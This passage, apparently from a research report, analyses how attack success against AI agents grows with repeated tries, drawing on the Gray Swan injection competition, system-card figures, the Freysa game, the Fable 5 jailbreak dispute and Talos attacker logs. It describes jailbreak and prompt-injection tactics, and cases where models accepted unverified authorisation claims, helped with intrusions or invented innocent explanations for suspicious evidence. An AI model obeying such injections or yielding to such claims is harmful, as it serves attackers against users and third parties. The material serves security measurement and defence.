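A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the best result for a defence is that an evaluation fails to show it is broken. Their own search failed in some scenarios, and contestants then broke every one of them. Franco's low success rates also apply only to particular attacks with particular settings, and a better attack could raise them.

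Such experiments also do not measure how often attacks succeed in practice. The researchers could send hundreds of suspicious queries without losing their accounts, and they could watch the agent after every attempt. Someone who sends a poisoned email to a stranger's assistant can do neither, and would have to practice on a copy of the assistant first.

Some of the laboratory advantages are easy to reproduce, though. Anyone can download an open-weight model and the published filters that run in front of it, and read their confidence scores directly. Few of the successful searches needed the full 800 queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46 queries, which an ordinary customer could send in an afternoon.

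The results also don't extend to systems in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because Nasr and colleagues left these out. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system was certain to fail however many queries the attacker made, because the planted text arrived too late to change the plan. But these systems can only do tasks that the agent can plan in advance.

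## Public competitions and developers' tests with many attempts

Most of the attacks in the previous section came from a single program. In public competitions, hundreds of people attack the same models, and in developers' tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of tries. Both produce success rates by number of attempts, but an "attempt" means something different in almost every test.

### The Gray Swan competition

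*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several AI developers sponsored it. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

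Each of the 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant writes the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives no hint in its final reply that anything unusual happened. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model graded the reply.

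The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would have been higher without the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the other conditions in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and met the other conditions in about a quarter of those.

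Opus 4.5 looks much weaker when the results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. It withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. This count, unlike ASR@N, includes every distinct text that worked, even when several worked in the same scenario.

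### How the rules shaped the results

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action the agent had to take, and could read its reply and try again. Gray Swan also asked the companies to switch off any filters in front of their models, and ran most models without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it answers. But participants could plant only one piece of text and could not follow it up later in the conversation.

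Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to such single-turn attacks. This is reasonable with respect to the attacker's knowledge. But a persistent attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.5 could still be higher than 0.5%, because that figure is an average over single attempts, many of them by beginners.

The average participant made 585 attempts, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of all activity, or nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The results therefore mostly reflect the attempts of a few dozen practised people. This concentration probably did not distort the ranking of the models much, because participants saw only made-up model names, between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers.

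Participants also read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded. The success rate was therefore 12.8% per submission, or 3.2% per attempt.

The prize money comes to about $4.60 per successful attack. People competing for money have a reason to reuse an idea that works, and some clearly did. One participant wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes in wording, the template produced 63 successful attacks in 21 scenarios on nine models. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates but not near copies like these, so the success rates partly reflect how often participants reused attacks that worked.

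### Which attacks transfer to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. The attacks that had worked on the most resistant model transferred best.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
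| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attacker who cannot practise on the target would therefore do better to practise on the most resistant model available. This takes longer, but the resulting attack is more likely to work on other models. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated these figures. The set included only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, so the top row is based on much less data than the others.

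The injections that people wrote against Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated, unlike most of the wordings found by Best-of-N Jailbreaking. An attacker who had rehearsed one of these injections would therefore have about an even chance of succeeding with a single email.

Two models that were not originally included were also tested. Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't show how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist people attacking it directly.

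### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures resistance to jailbreaks by how long its specialists need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests since November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the institute found that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The specialists eventually succeeded against every system.

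Davies attributes the gains to the developers' engineering work rather than to the models' growing intelligence. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same for prompt injections. Across 13 models, the correlation between score on a science test and attack success rate was −0.31, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation and was not statistically significant.

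Hours of work can't be converted into a number of queries, because an expert may spend most of an afternoon thinking and send few prompts, while a program can send thousands in the same time. The seven hours also need to be spent only once, since a universal jailbreak works for everyone who has it until the developer changes the model or its filters.

### What developers count as an attempt

Most of the published attack success rates by number of attempts come from Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports it releases with new models. In early 2026, VentureBeat presented this as the work of one developer in a field that had long left prompt injection unmeasured. The cards use several tests, and the attacker's position varies between them.

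| Test | What one attempt is | What the attacker learned from the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming (ART), used for Opus 4.5 | An attack from a preselected set | Nothing |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), used for Opus 5 | An attack from a preselected set | Nothing |
| Shade in coding, used for Opus 5 | An injection from an automated attacker | Nothing while training, which used earlier models on the same scenarios |
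| Shade in computer use, used for Opus 5 | An injection from an automated attacker | The attacker optimised directly against the test scenarios |
| Browser test, used for Opus 5 | An injection by professional testers | Anthropic describes the test as adaptive |

Gray Swan built ART and IPI from attacks that people wrote in its competitions, choosing those that worked on several models. Ten attempts in these tests are ten different ready-made attacks. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers.

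The system cards also use "attack success rate" in two senses: the share of all attempts that succeed, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (ASR@N). The two are easy to confuse in a browser test of Opus 4.5, where Anthropic gave an attacker 100 tries in each environment and reported a 1.4% success rate with its newest safeguards. The 1.4% is a share of the attacks the model encountered. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

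### Rates for successive models

Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reproduces the chart that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, 2025). The chart shows the chance that at least one attack from the ART set succeeds.

| Model, with extended thinking | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
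|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 is the most resistant in every column, but its lead shrinks as the attacker gets more tries. GPT-5.1 failed 2.7 times as often as Opus 4.5 when the attacker had one try, and 1.4 times as often when the attacker had a hundred. Willison concludes that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

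Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 also reports results with Shade. In coding with extended thinking, the attack success rate was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% when the attacker could refine the attack over 200 attempts. In computer use, where the model operates a computer with mouse and keyboard, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts when extended thinking was on. Without extended thinking, the success rate in computer use was 0.7% for one attempt and 28.6% for 200.

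Some safeguards did little to protect the older Sonnet 4.5 against repeated attempts. In computer use with extended thinking, they lowered the attack success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, however, attacks succeeded in 12 of 14 scenarios (85.7%) without the safeguards and 13 of 14 (92.9%) with them. That increase is probably due to chance, since it amounts to one scenario.

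According to VentureBeat, the next model, Opus 4.6 (February 2026), withstood all 200 attempts in coding even without safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 appears much less robust than Opus 4.5, which had a rate of zero in that setting, but it may have faced stronger attacks, which Anthropic had promised to develop in response to the zero.

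By Opus 5, later in 2026, Claude models were doing so well on ART that it no longer showed differences between releases. Anthropic replaced it with IPI, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. Because the attacks and scenarios are different, the results below are not comparable with those from ART.

| Model | 1 try | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
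| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that series, succeeded more often than a series of fifteen attempts against Opus 5. Extra safeguards do not explain Anthropic's lead, because it ran its own models without them and ran its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. The choice of attacks could explain the lead. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants had attacked that model while writing the attacks in the set.

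Small differences in this table mean little. The Decoder gives a rate of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic treats its findings on Mythos 5's resistance to attacks as applying to Fable 5 too. Their successors are also a single model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two should therefore resist ordinary prompt injections about equally well.

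### Checking whether all scenarios are equally hard

If every scenario were equally hard and the tries were independent, the success rate after N tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the single-try rate. For Opus 4.5 on ART, 4.7% per try would become 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The same calculation can be done for the other tests, because the system card for Opus 5 gives success rates per attempt and per scenario.

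| Model and test | Rate per try | Tries | Expected if all were equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1, ART | 12.6% | 10 | 74% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

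The measured rate is lower in every row, so attacks succeed far more often in some scenarios than in others. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 failed about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, an average of 0.54%, and all the failures were in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the 2,600 attempts across the other 13.

Splitting the scenarios into two groups also reproduces the ART results for Opus 4.5. If 37% of scenarios never break and each try at the rest succeeds with probability 7.5%, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what the test found. These rates are not enough to determine whether the resistant scenarios are unbreakable or only need thousands of tries. The split fits other models less well. For GPT-5.1, it predicts a rate of 69% after ten tries, but the measured rate was 58.2%, which suggests that the scenarios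 vary more in difficulty.

The gap could come from similarities between attacks as well as differences between scenarios. Some of the attacks may be too alike to count as independent tries, especially when the attacker adapts, because one success leads to many variants.

Because of this gap, an operator's forecasts based on the single-try rate will overstate the danger in most scenarios and understate it in a few, and a real attacker can choose those few. An attacker who found the one vulnerable computer-use scenario would need 30 tries on Opus 5 for a 90% chance of success, if the 7.5% rate held. At the average rate of 0.54%, the attacker would need 426 tries.

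### Why a fixed set of attacks sets no bound

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows that a model resists those attacks. Anthropic's system cards warn that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, and the Gray Swan data show how large the error can be. On the 2,679 collected attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. Only 44 of the attacks came from people who had succeeded against Opus 4.5. These worked at least half the time when repeated, so they account for at least 22 of the failures.

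Without those 44 attacks, Opus 4.5 would have failed at most 1.7% of the time. But people who attacked it directly had found, in 13 scenarios, attacks that usually or often worked again. A new model is always tested this way, without attacks written against it, because nobody has had time to write them. The bias is largest for the most resistant models, since attacks that beat weaker models rarely work on them.

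The ranking of models can also change with the test. All the results below come from the Opus 5 system card, for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Model | IPI, 15 tries | Coding scenarios broken, 200 tries | Computer-use scenarios broken, 200 tries | Browser scenarios broken, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
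| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the fixed IPI set but best in the browser. Mythos 5 was second best on IPI, but attackers succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. A company choosing a model for a browser agent by its IPI score would have rejected Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the four in the browser.

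Shade's training makes the coding results harder to interpret. Shade was trained on the same 40 scenarios used to test Opus 5, but against earlier models, so the test measures how well its attacks transfer to a new model. Its attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of the models used in training, part of that gap comes from Shade's having trained against it. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

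In the browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with *auto mode* switched on. Auto mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder points out that this result applies only with that protection. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable by attacks of the same kind, at 95% confidence. Attackers also had only ten tries per scenario, fewer than the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed.

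Good results on a test also don't show that a model resists attacks by routes the test leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste into the conversation. An attacker can exploit it by getting a user to paste in text from a doctored document, without placing anything on a web page the agent visits.

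## Cases recorded outside the laboratory

In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' machines. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online.

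The attackers rarely needed anything like the searches described so far. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding or trick wording. Usually the attacker claimed to own the target or to be doing authorised security work, and the model went ahead without asking for proof. The table covers some of the operations Talos reconstructed.

| Project | How the model responded | Outcome |
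|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding targets with traffic | Complied at first, later objected again and again | The operator already had the basic tool, and apparently nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs |
| Attacks on apps inside the messaging service Telegram | Refused, despite long efforts to persuade it | The operator switched to a model without such refusals, which copied a database of over 1,300 users |
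| Automated break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia | Hardly ever objected | Several successful break-ins |
| Security tests of Brazilian websites | Refused some requests, accepted comparable ones in other conversations | Over 500 commands run by the model |
| A novice's hunt for bug-bounty payments | Often demanded proof of authorisation | Repeating the claim was sometimes enough |

The operator of the Brazilian tests did run one exhaustive search, but it targeted a website's login page. The model tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. In other conversations, a short claim of ownership was enough to get the model to help attack passwords.

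In one logged case, an attacker used the model's replies to get past its objection. The operator of a bulk-mail business wanted to send a fake account notice to tens of millions of addresses, and asked the model about the legal position. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up with the sender. The operator disputed the law, and the model conceded some points but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former members of the company's own site. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew the objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

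That took two arguments in one conversation, with no replay. The operator learned from the refusal which fact was missing and supplied it, whereas a classifier's label would have shown only that the attempt had failed.

### How far the logs can be trusted

The Talos logs suggest that criminals are not running elaborate searches on language models, but they are weaker evidence about what criminals could do if plain claims stopped working. An attacker has no reason to send 500 queries when the first succeeds, and the operator of the Telegram attacks found it easier to change models than to keep arguing.

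The requests were also unusually easy to justify. A security tester and an attacker may both ask for a scan of the same server, so a model that helps the tester has to rely partly on what the user says. A claim of permission would be much less likely to get someone instructions for making a nerve agent.

Talos concludes that the models' safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged, but its own cases are more mixed. One model refused to run a third-party exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. Talos does not report the number of attempts in any operation, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. It also includes no response from the developers.

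Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had made a broader form of this argument in the position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They used three case studies from practice to argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs. Researchers had by then used query-based searches to fool commercial vision services, but only as demonstrations.

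"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is easy to read too broadly, because an attacker can query a model without computing gradients. A spammer who keeps changing a message until it gets past the filter computes no gradients, but follows the same trial-and-error loop as Lowd and Meek's algorithm.

### Operations that tested repeatedly

In some recent operations, attackers did repeatedly test and revise their inputs. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) draws on chat logs and other files from the infrastructure of attackers who targeted Mexican government bodies. The logs contain jailbreak attempts and successive rewrites of prompts, which show that the attackers were testing the language model itself. The campaign collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data, but Claude helped at several stages, so the jailbreaks alone do not account for all of it.

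The clearest case of an automated loop targeted security products rather than an AI system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to continue until no product detected it. The operators staged the new version for use against victims only after it went undetected.

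Like the spammer with the test account, the attacker rehearsed with label-only feedback (detected or not detected). The attacker used Claude for assistance, and the target was the security software. Anthropic refers to "static detections", so the software may have been matching known patterns rather than using a trained classifier. The company does not say how many rounds there were. It identified more than 20 targeted organisations, and the operation took mail records from at least eight. Anthropic disrupted the activity and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies.

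A group of Chinese-speaking operators practised attacks on ordinary software in a similar way. Their agents wrote code to exploit suspected flaws in network appliances, tested it on the group's own copies and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in a month.

Another case in Anthropic's report does involve an AI target. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing environment, causing it to release the credentials it held, including keys to several developers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful approach with slight changes for each. Anthropic does not report how many of these attacks succeeded.

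The group's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Records of failed attempts like these are rare, and this one comes from Anthropic, the company whose defences held.

### The Freysa game

In November 2024, the prize in a public game was the money held by an AI agent called Freysa. Freysa could transfer the money but had been instructed not to. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to make the transfer. Willison (2024) reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people had sent 482 messages by the end.

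The winner told Freysa that the function for paying out money was also the one for receiving it, then offered a donation. Freysa approved the "incoming" transfer and paid out the whole pool, worth $47,316 according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. The operators did not contest the result, and Freysa's account on X announced that humanity had prevailed.

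Under the rules, the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, so the price doubled about every 89 messages. Willison gives the final price as $444.36, and The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* gives it as $449.22. At that point, another hundred messages would have cost about $67,000, more than the prize. An attacker using a normal commercial interface pays cents for a hundred messages.

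The players also could not repeat an attempt under the same conditions. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* describes an agent that draws on earlier messages, and the log in Observable's *Possibly the winning conversation* appears to combine earlier players' messages into one long exchange. Freysa was therefore in a slightly different state for each new message. One player's failed attempt could help or hurt the next, so 1 in 482 is not an estimate of a fixed chance per attempt.

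The system prompt and source code were public, so anyone could have built a private copy and replayed attacks on it for far less than the official fee. There is no record of whether the winner did this. The 482 paid messages are therefore the minimum number of tries behind the result, and the true total may be much higher.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was released only to a small group of trusted organisations, but it has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and outputs in fields such as cybersecurity. When the classifiers block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

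Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model using several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* does not report how many attempts this took. Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals but had not defeated the classifiers. It also found that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only publicly available information.

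The fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain the answers that came from another model, though Anthropic did not say so. If it does, the attacker counted replies from the wrong system as successes, which is the kind of judging error that inflates laboratory results.

The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. By the usual definition, getting a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak, even if the same information is in every library. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. That is a reasonable test of danger, but a screenshot can show that the model's training failed without meeting it. The distinction was soon lost in retelling. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote simply that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks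 within days.

#### The report that took the model offline

Separately, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, once, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

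The documented search is very short. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of it by Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

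Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the technique narrow and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later checked what the technique had gained, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

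That comparison is good evidence that the output added little danger, but it does not show what the same rewording would have produced on harder code. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The bug-bounty firm 0DIN had meanwhile tested Fable 5 on its first day with jailbreaks it already knew. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These were transferred attacks, with no search against the new model, and Hall expected the number to rise once testing could resume. Although 0DIN's business depends on such findings, its figures show a large improvement between models. Most claims from this episode include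 no such comparison.

#### Should retries lower the severity?

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the first version, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low on "ease of weaponization", while one that works on the first or second try scores high.

Replay makes that rule doubtful, because a program can retry a thousand times unattended, so a large number of tries need not mean much human effort. An attacker may also need thousands of queries to find a wording but only one to use it. A fuller draft from Anthropic deals with part of this problem by scoring ease of weaponization as if the attacker already has the technique. The draft scores the work of finding the technique separately, under "discoverability", where a technique that is already public gets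 the full score.

### A hacking tool built on Claude

After private trial and error, someone using the name Trim posted on a Russian-language crime forum, describing six methods for getting Claude Opus to help with malware. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates this first post to 13 March 2026, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 31 March.

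One of the six methods uses replay directly. After a refusal, the user opens a new conversation and sends a milder version of the request. Trim, a newcomer who openly wanted to build a reputation on the forum, claimed that this works "in 90% of cases" but did not say how many requests or tries the figure was based on. Another forum user confirmed some of the methods, but those results cannot be checked either.

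When Claude still refused a request, Trim recommended switching to other models, and finally to an open-weight model with its refusals removed, run on a rented server. The operator in the Talos logs did the same after failing to persuade a model. Trim also reported buying access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4, so losing an account to a ban hardly matters.

On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for vulnerabilities. It combines Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5 with 14 conventional scanning tools and, according to the advertisement, delivers a report in under ten minutes. Trim offered the first fifty testers free access and looked for partners to make money from it. Maor calls the tool commercially deployed but names no paying customer or victim, and records no response from Anthropic.

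The product's instructions to Opus 4.8 reportedly came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor considers the leak enormously significant, because an attacker who knows the exact rules no longer has to probe blindly. Anthropic says that revealing a system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it publishes its own. Fable 5's classifiers work separately from the system prompt, and knowing the prompt does not reveal which requests they flag. This weakens Maor's argument, because the article assumes that the prompt is the main barrier.

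### Text written for automated judges

Other people want an AI system to judge them favourably, and they often have only one chance with the system that will judge them. In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions, in white or tiny letters, for AI systems to give favourable reviews to the papers containing them. It found them in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. One co-author said a paper would be withdrawn. Another defended the practice as a check on reviewers who let AI do their work. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared that hiding such text to win a good review was scientific misconduct.

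Authors could easily test hidden instructions before submitting a paper. They can give the paper to the chatbots that reviewers are likely to use, ask for a score with and without the hidden text, and repeat until the text reliably changes the score. The Nikkei report documents no such testing. Most of the instructions were blunt orders of one to three sentences, which suggests that their authors had not tried many wordings, although they might also have chosen a blunt order after trying many.

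Sellers get better feedback, because a company that wants AI assistants to recommend its products can ask them for recommendations every day from its own account and see where it ranks. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "summarise with AI" buttons on web pages. The buttons opened the reader's assistant with an extra instruction, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools for building these buttons were freely available, so a company could add one to its site without testing anything.

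Researchers have documented the search itself in the laboratory. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) optimised a string of text on a fictitious coffee machine's page until a language model was much more likely to recommend the machine first. Their method used gradients from an open-weight model, which a shopkeeper is unlikely to compute.

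Hidden text in CVs is common too, although applicants normally receive no score. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was detecting it in about 100,000 CVs a year. Some of that text is keywords rather than instructions, a practice that predates language models.

An applicant can also tune a CV openly, by asking a chatbot to score it against the job advertisement and revising it until the score rises. This is an adaptive search on a stand-in model, and it leaves nothing hidden in the CV for the employer to find. Nobody can say how common the practice is, because it looks the same as careful editing.

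Malware authors have tried the same approach on automated analysts. A program called Skynet, discovered in June 2025, contained text telling any AI system that examined it to report no malware. ReliaQuest's *Artificial intelligence tactics behind latest cyber threats* says that the technique did not yet work on updated models. Skynet's author could have discovered this by testing the program on one of those models, so they probably either didn't rehearse the attack, although they could have, or rehearsed it on an outdated copy.

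### Which attempts leave a record

Someone who tries twenty wordings on a new model without success has little reason to post about it. If a thousand people attack a model on its first weekend and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. Readers will see posts about those successes but not about the failures. The posts would look the same if only ten people had tried and all had succeeded.

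Sellers add to the distortion because claims of successful attacks are easy to make and attract customers. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that one day after Fable 5's release, a forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt. Actual use may be much less common than the talk suggests. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their social engineering tools.

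Other successful attacks never become public. Criminals have reason to keep a reliable jailbreak secret, because the developer can train against it once it is published, and careful criminals delete their logs. Talos could study only attackers who had left their logs exposed, so its sample leans towards careless ones, who may also be the most likely to rely on simply claiming to have permission.

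Developers hold the missing data on failed attacks. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and could in principle count refused attempts as well as successful ones. But it describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel rather than typical, and it can include only activity it detected. None of the cyberattacks in those cases used Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, but attackers may have preferred models that were easier to misuse, and any who got past the safeguards undetected would not be counted.

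Freysa is the only one of these cases in which every official try cost money and left a record. For the others, the number of failures is unknown, so nobody can calculate a success rate per try.

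## Experiments on people, who cannot be reset

Someone who tries to trick a bank clerk and fails cannot return to the moment before the conversation and tell a different story. With a language model, the attacker only has to open a new conversation. The argument that replay makes AI systems easier to attack than people rests on five premises about people:

1. They remember earlier attempts.
2. A failed attempt makes them suspicious, so the next one is less likely to work.
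3. They can report the attacker or retaliate.
4. They differ from one another, so a trick that worked on one person may fail on the next.
5. Approaching them takes time.

The first two premises change the mathematics of repeated tries. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving a person at the first attempt, and every failure halves the chance for the next one. If p_k is the chance at attempt k after all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

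1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

With these numbers, the attacker's overall chance of success never exceeds 19%, however many attempts they make. If the chance per attempt stayed at 10%, as replay allows, the overall chance would reach 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty.

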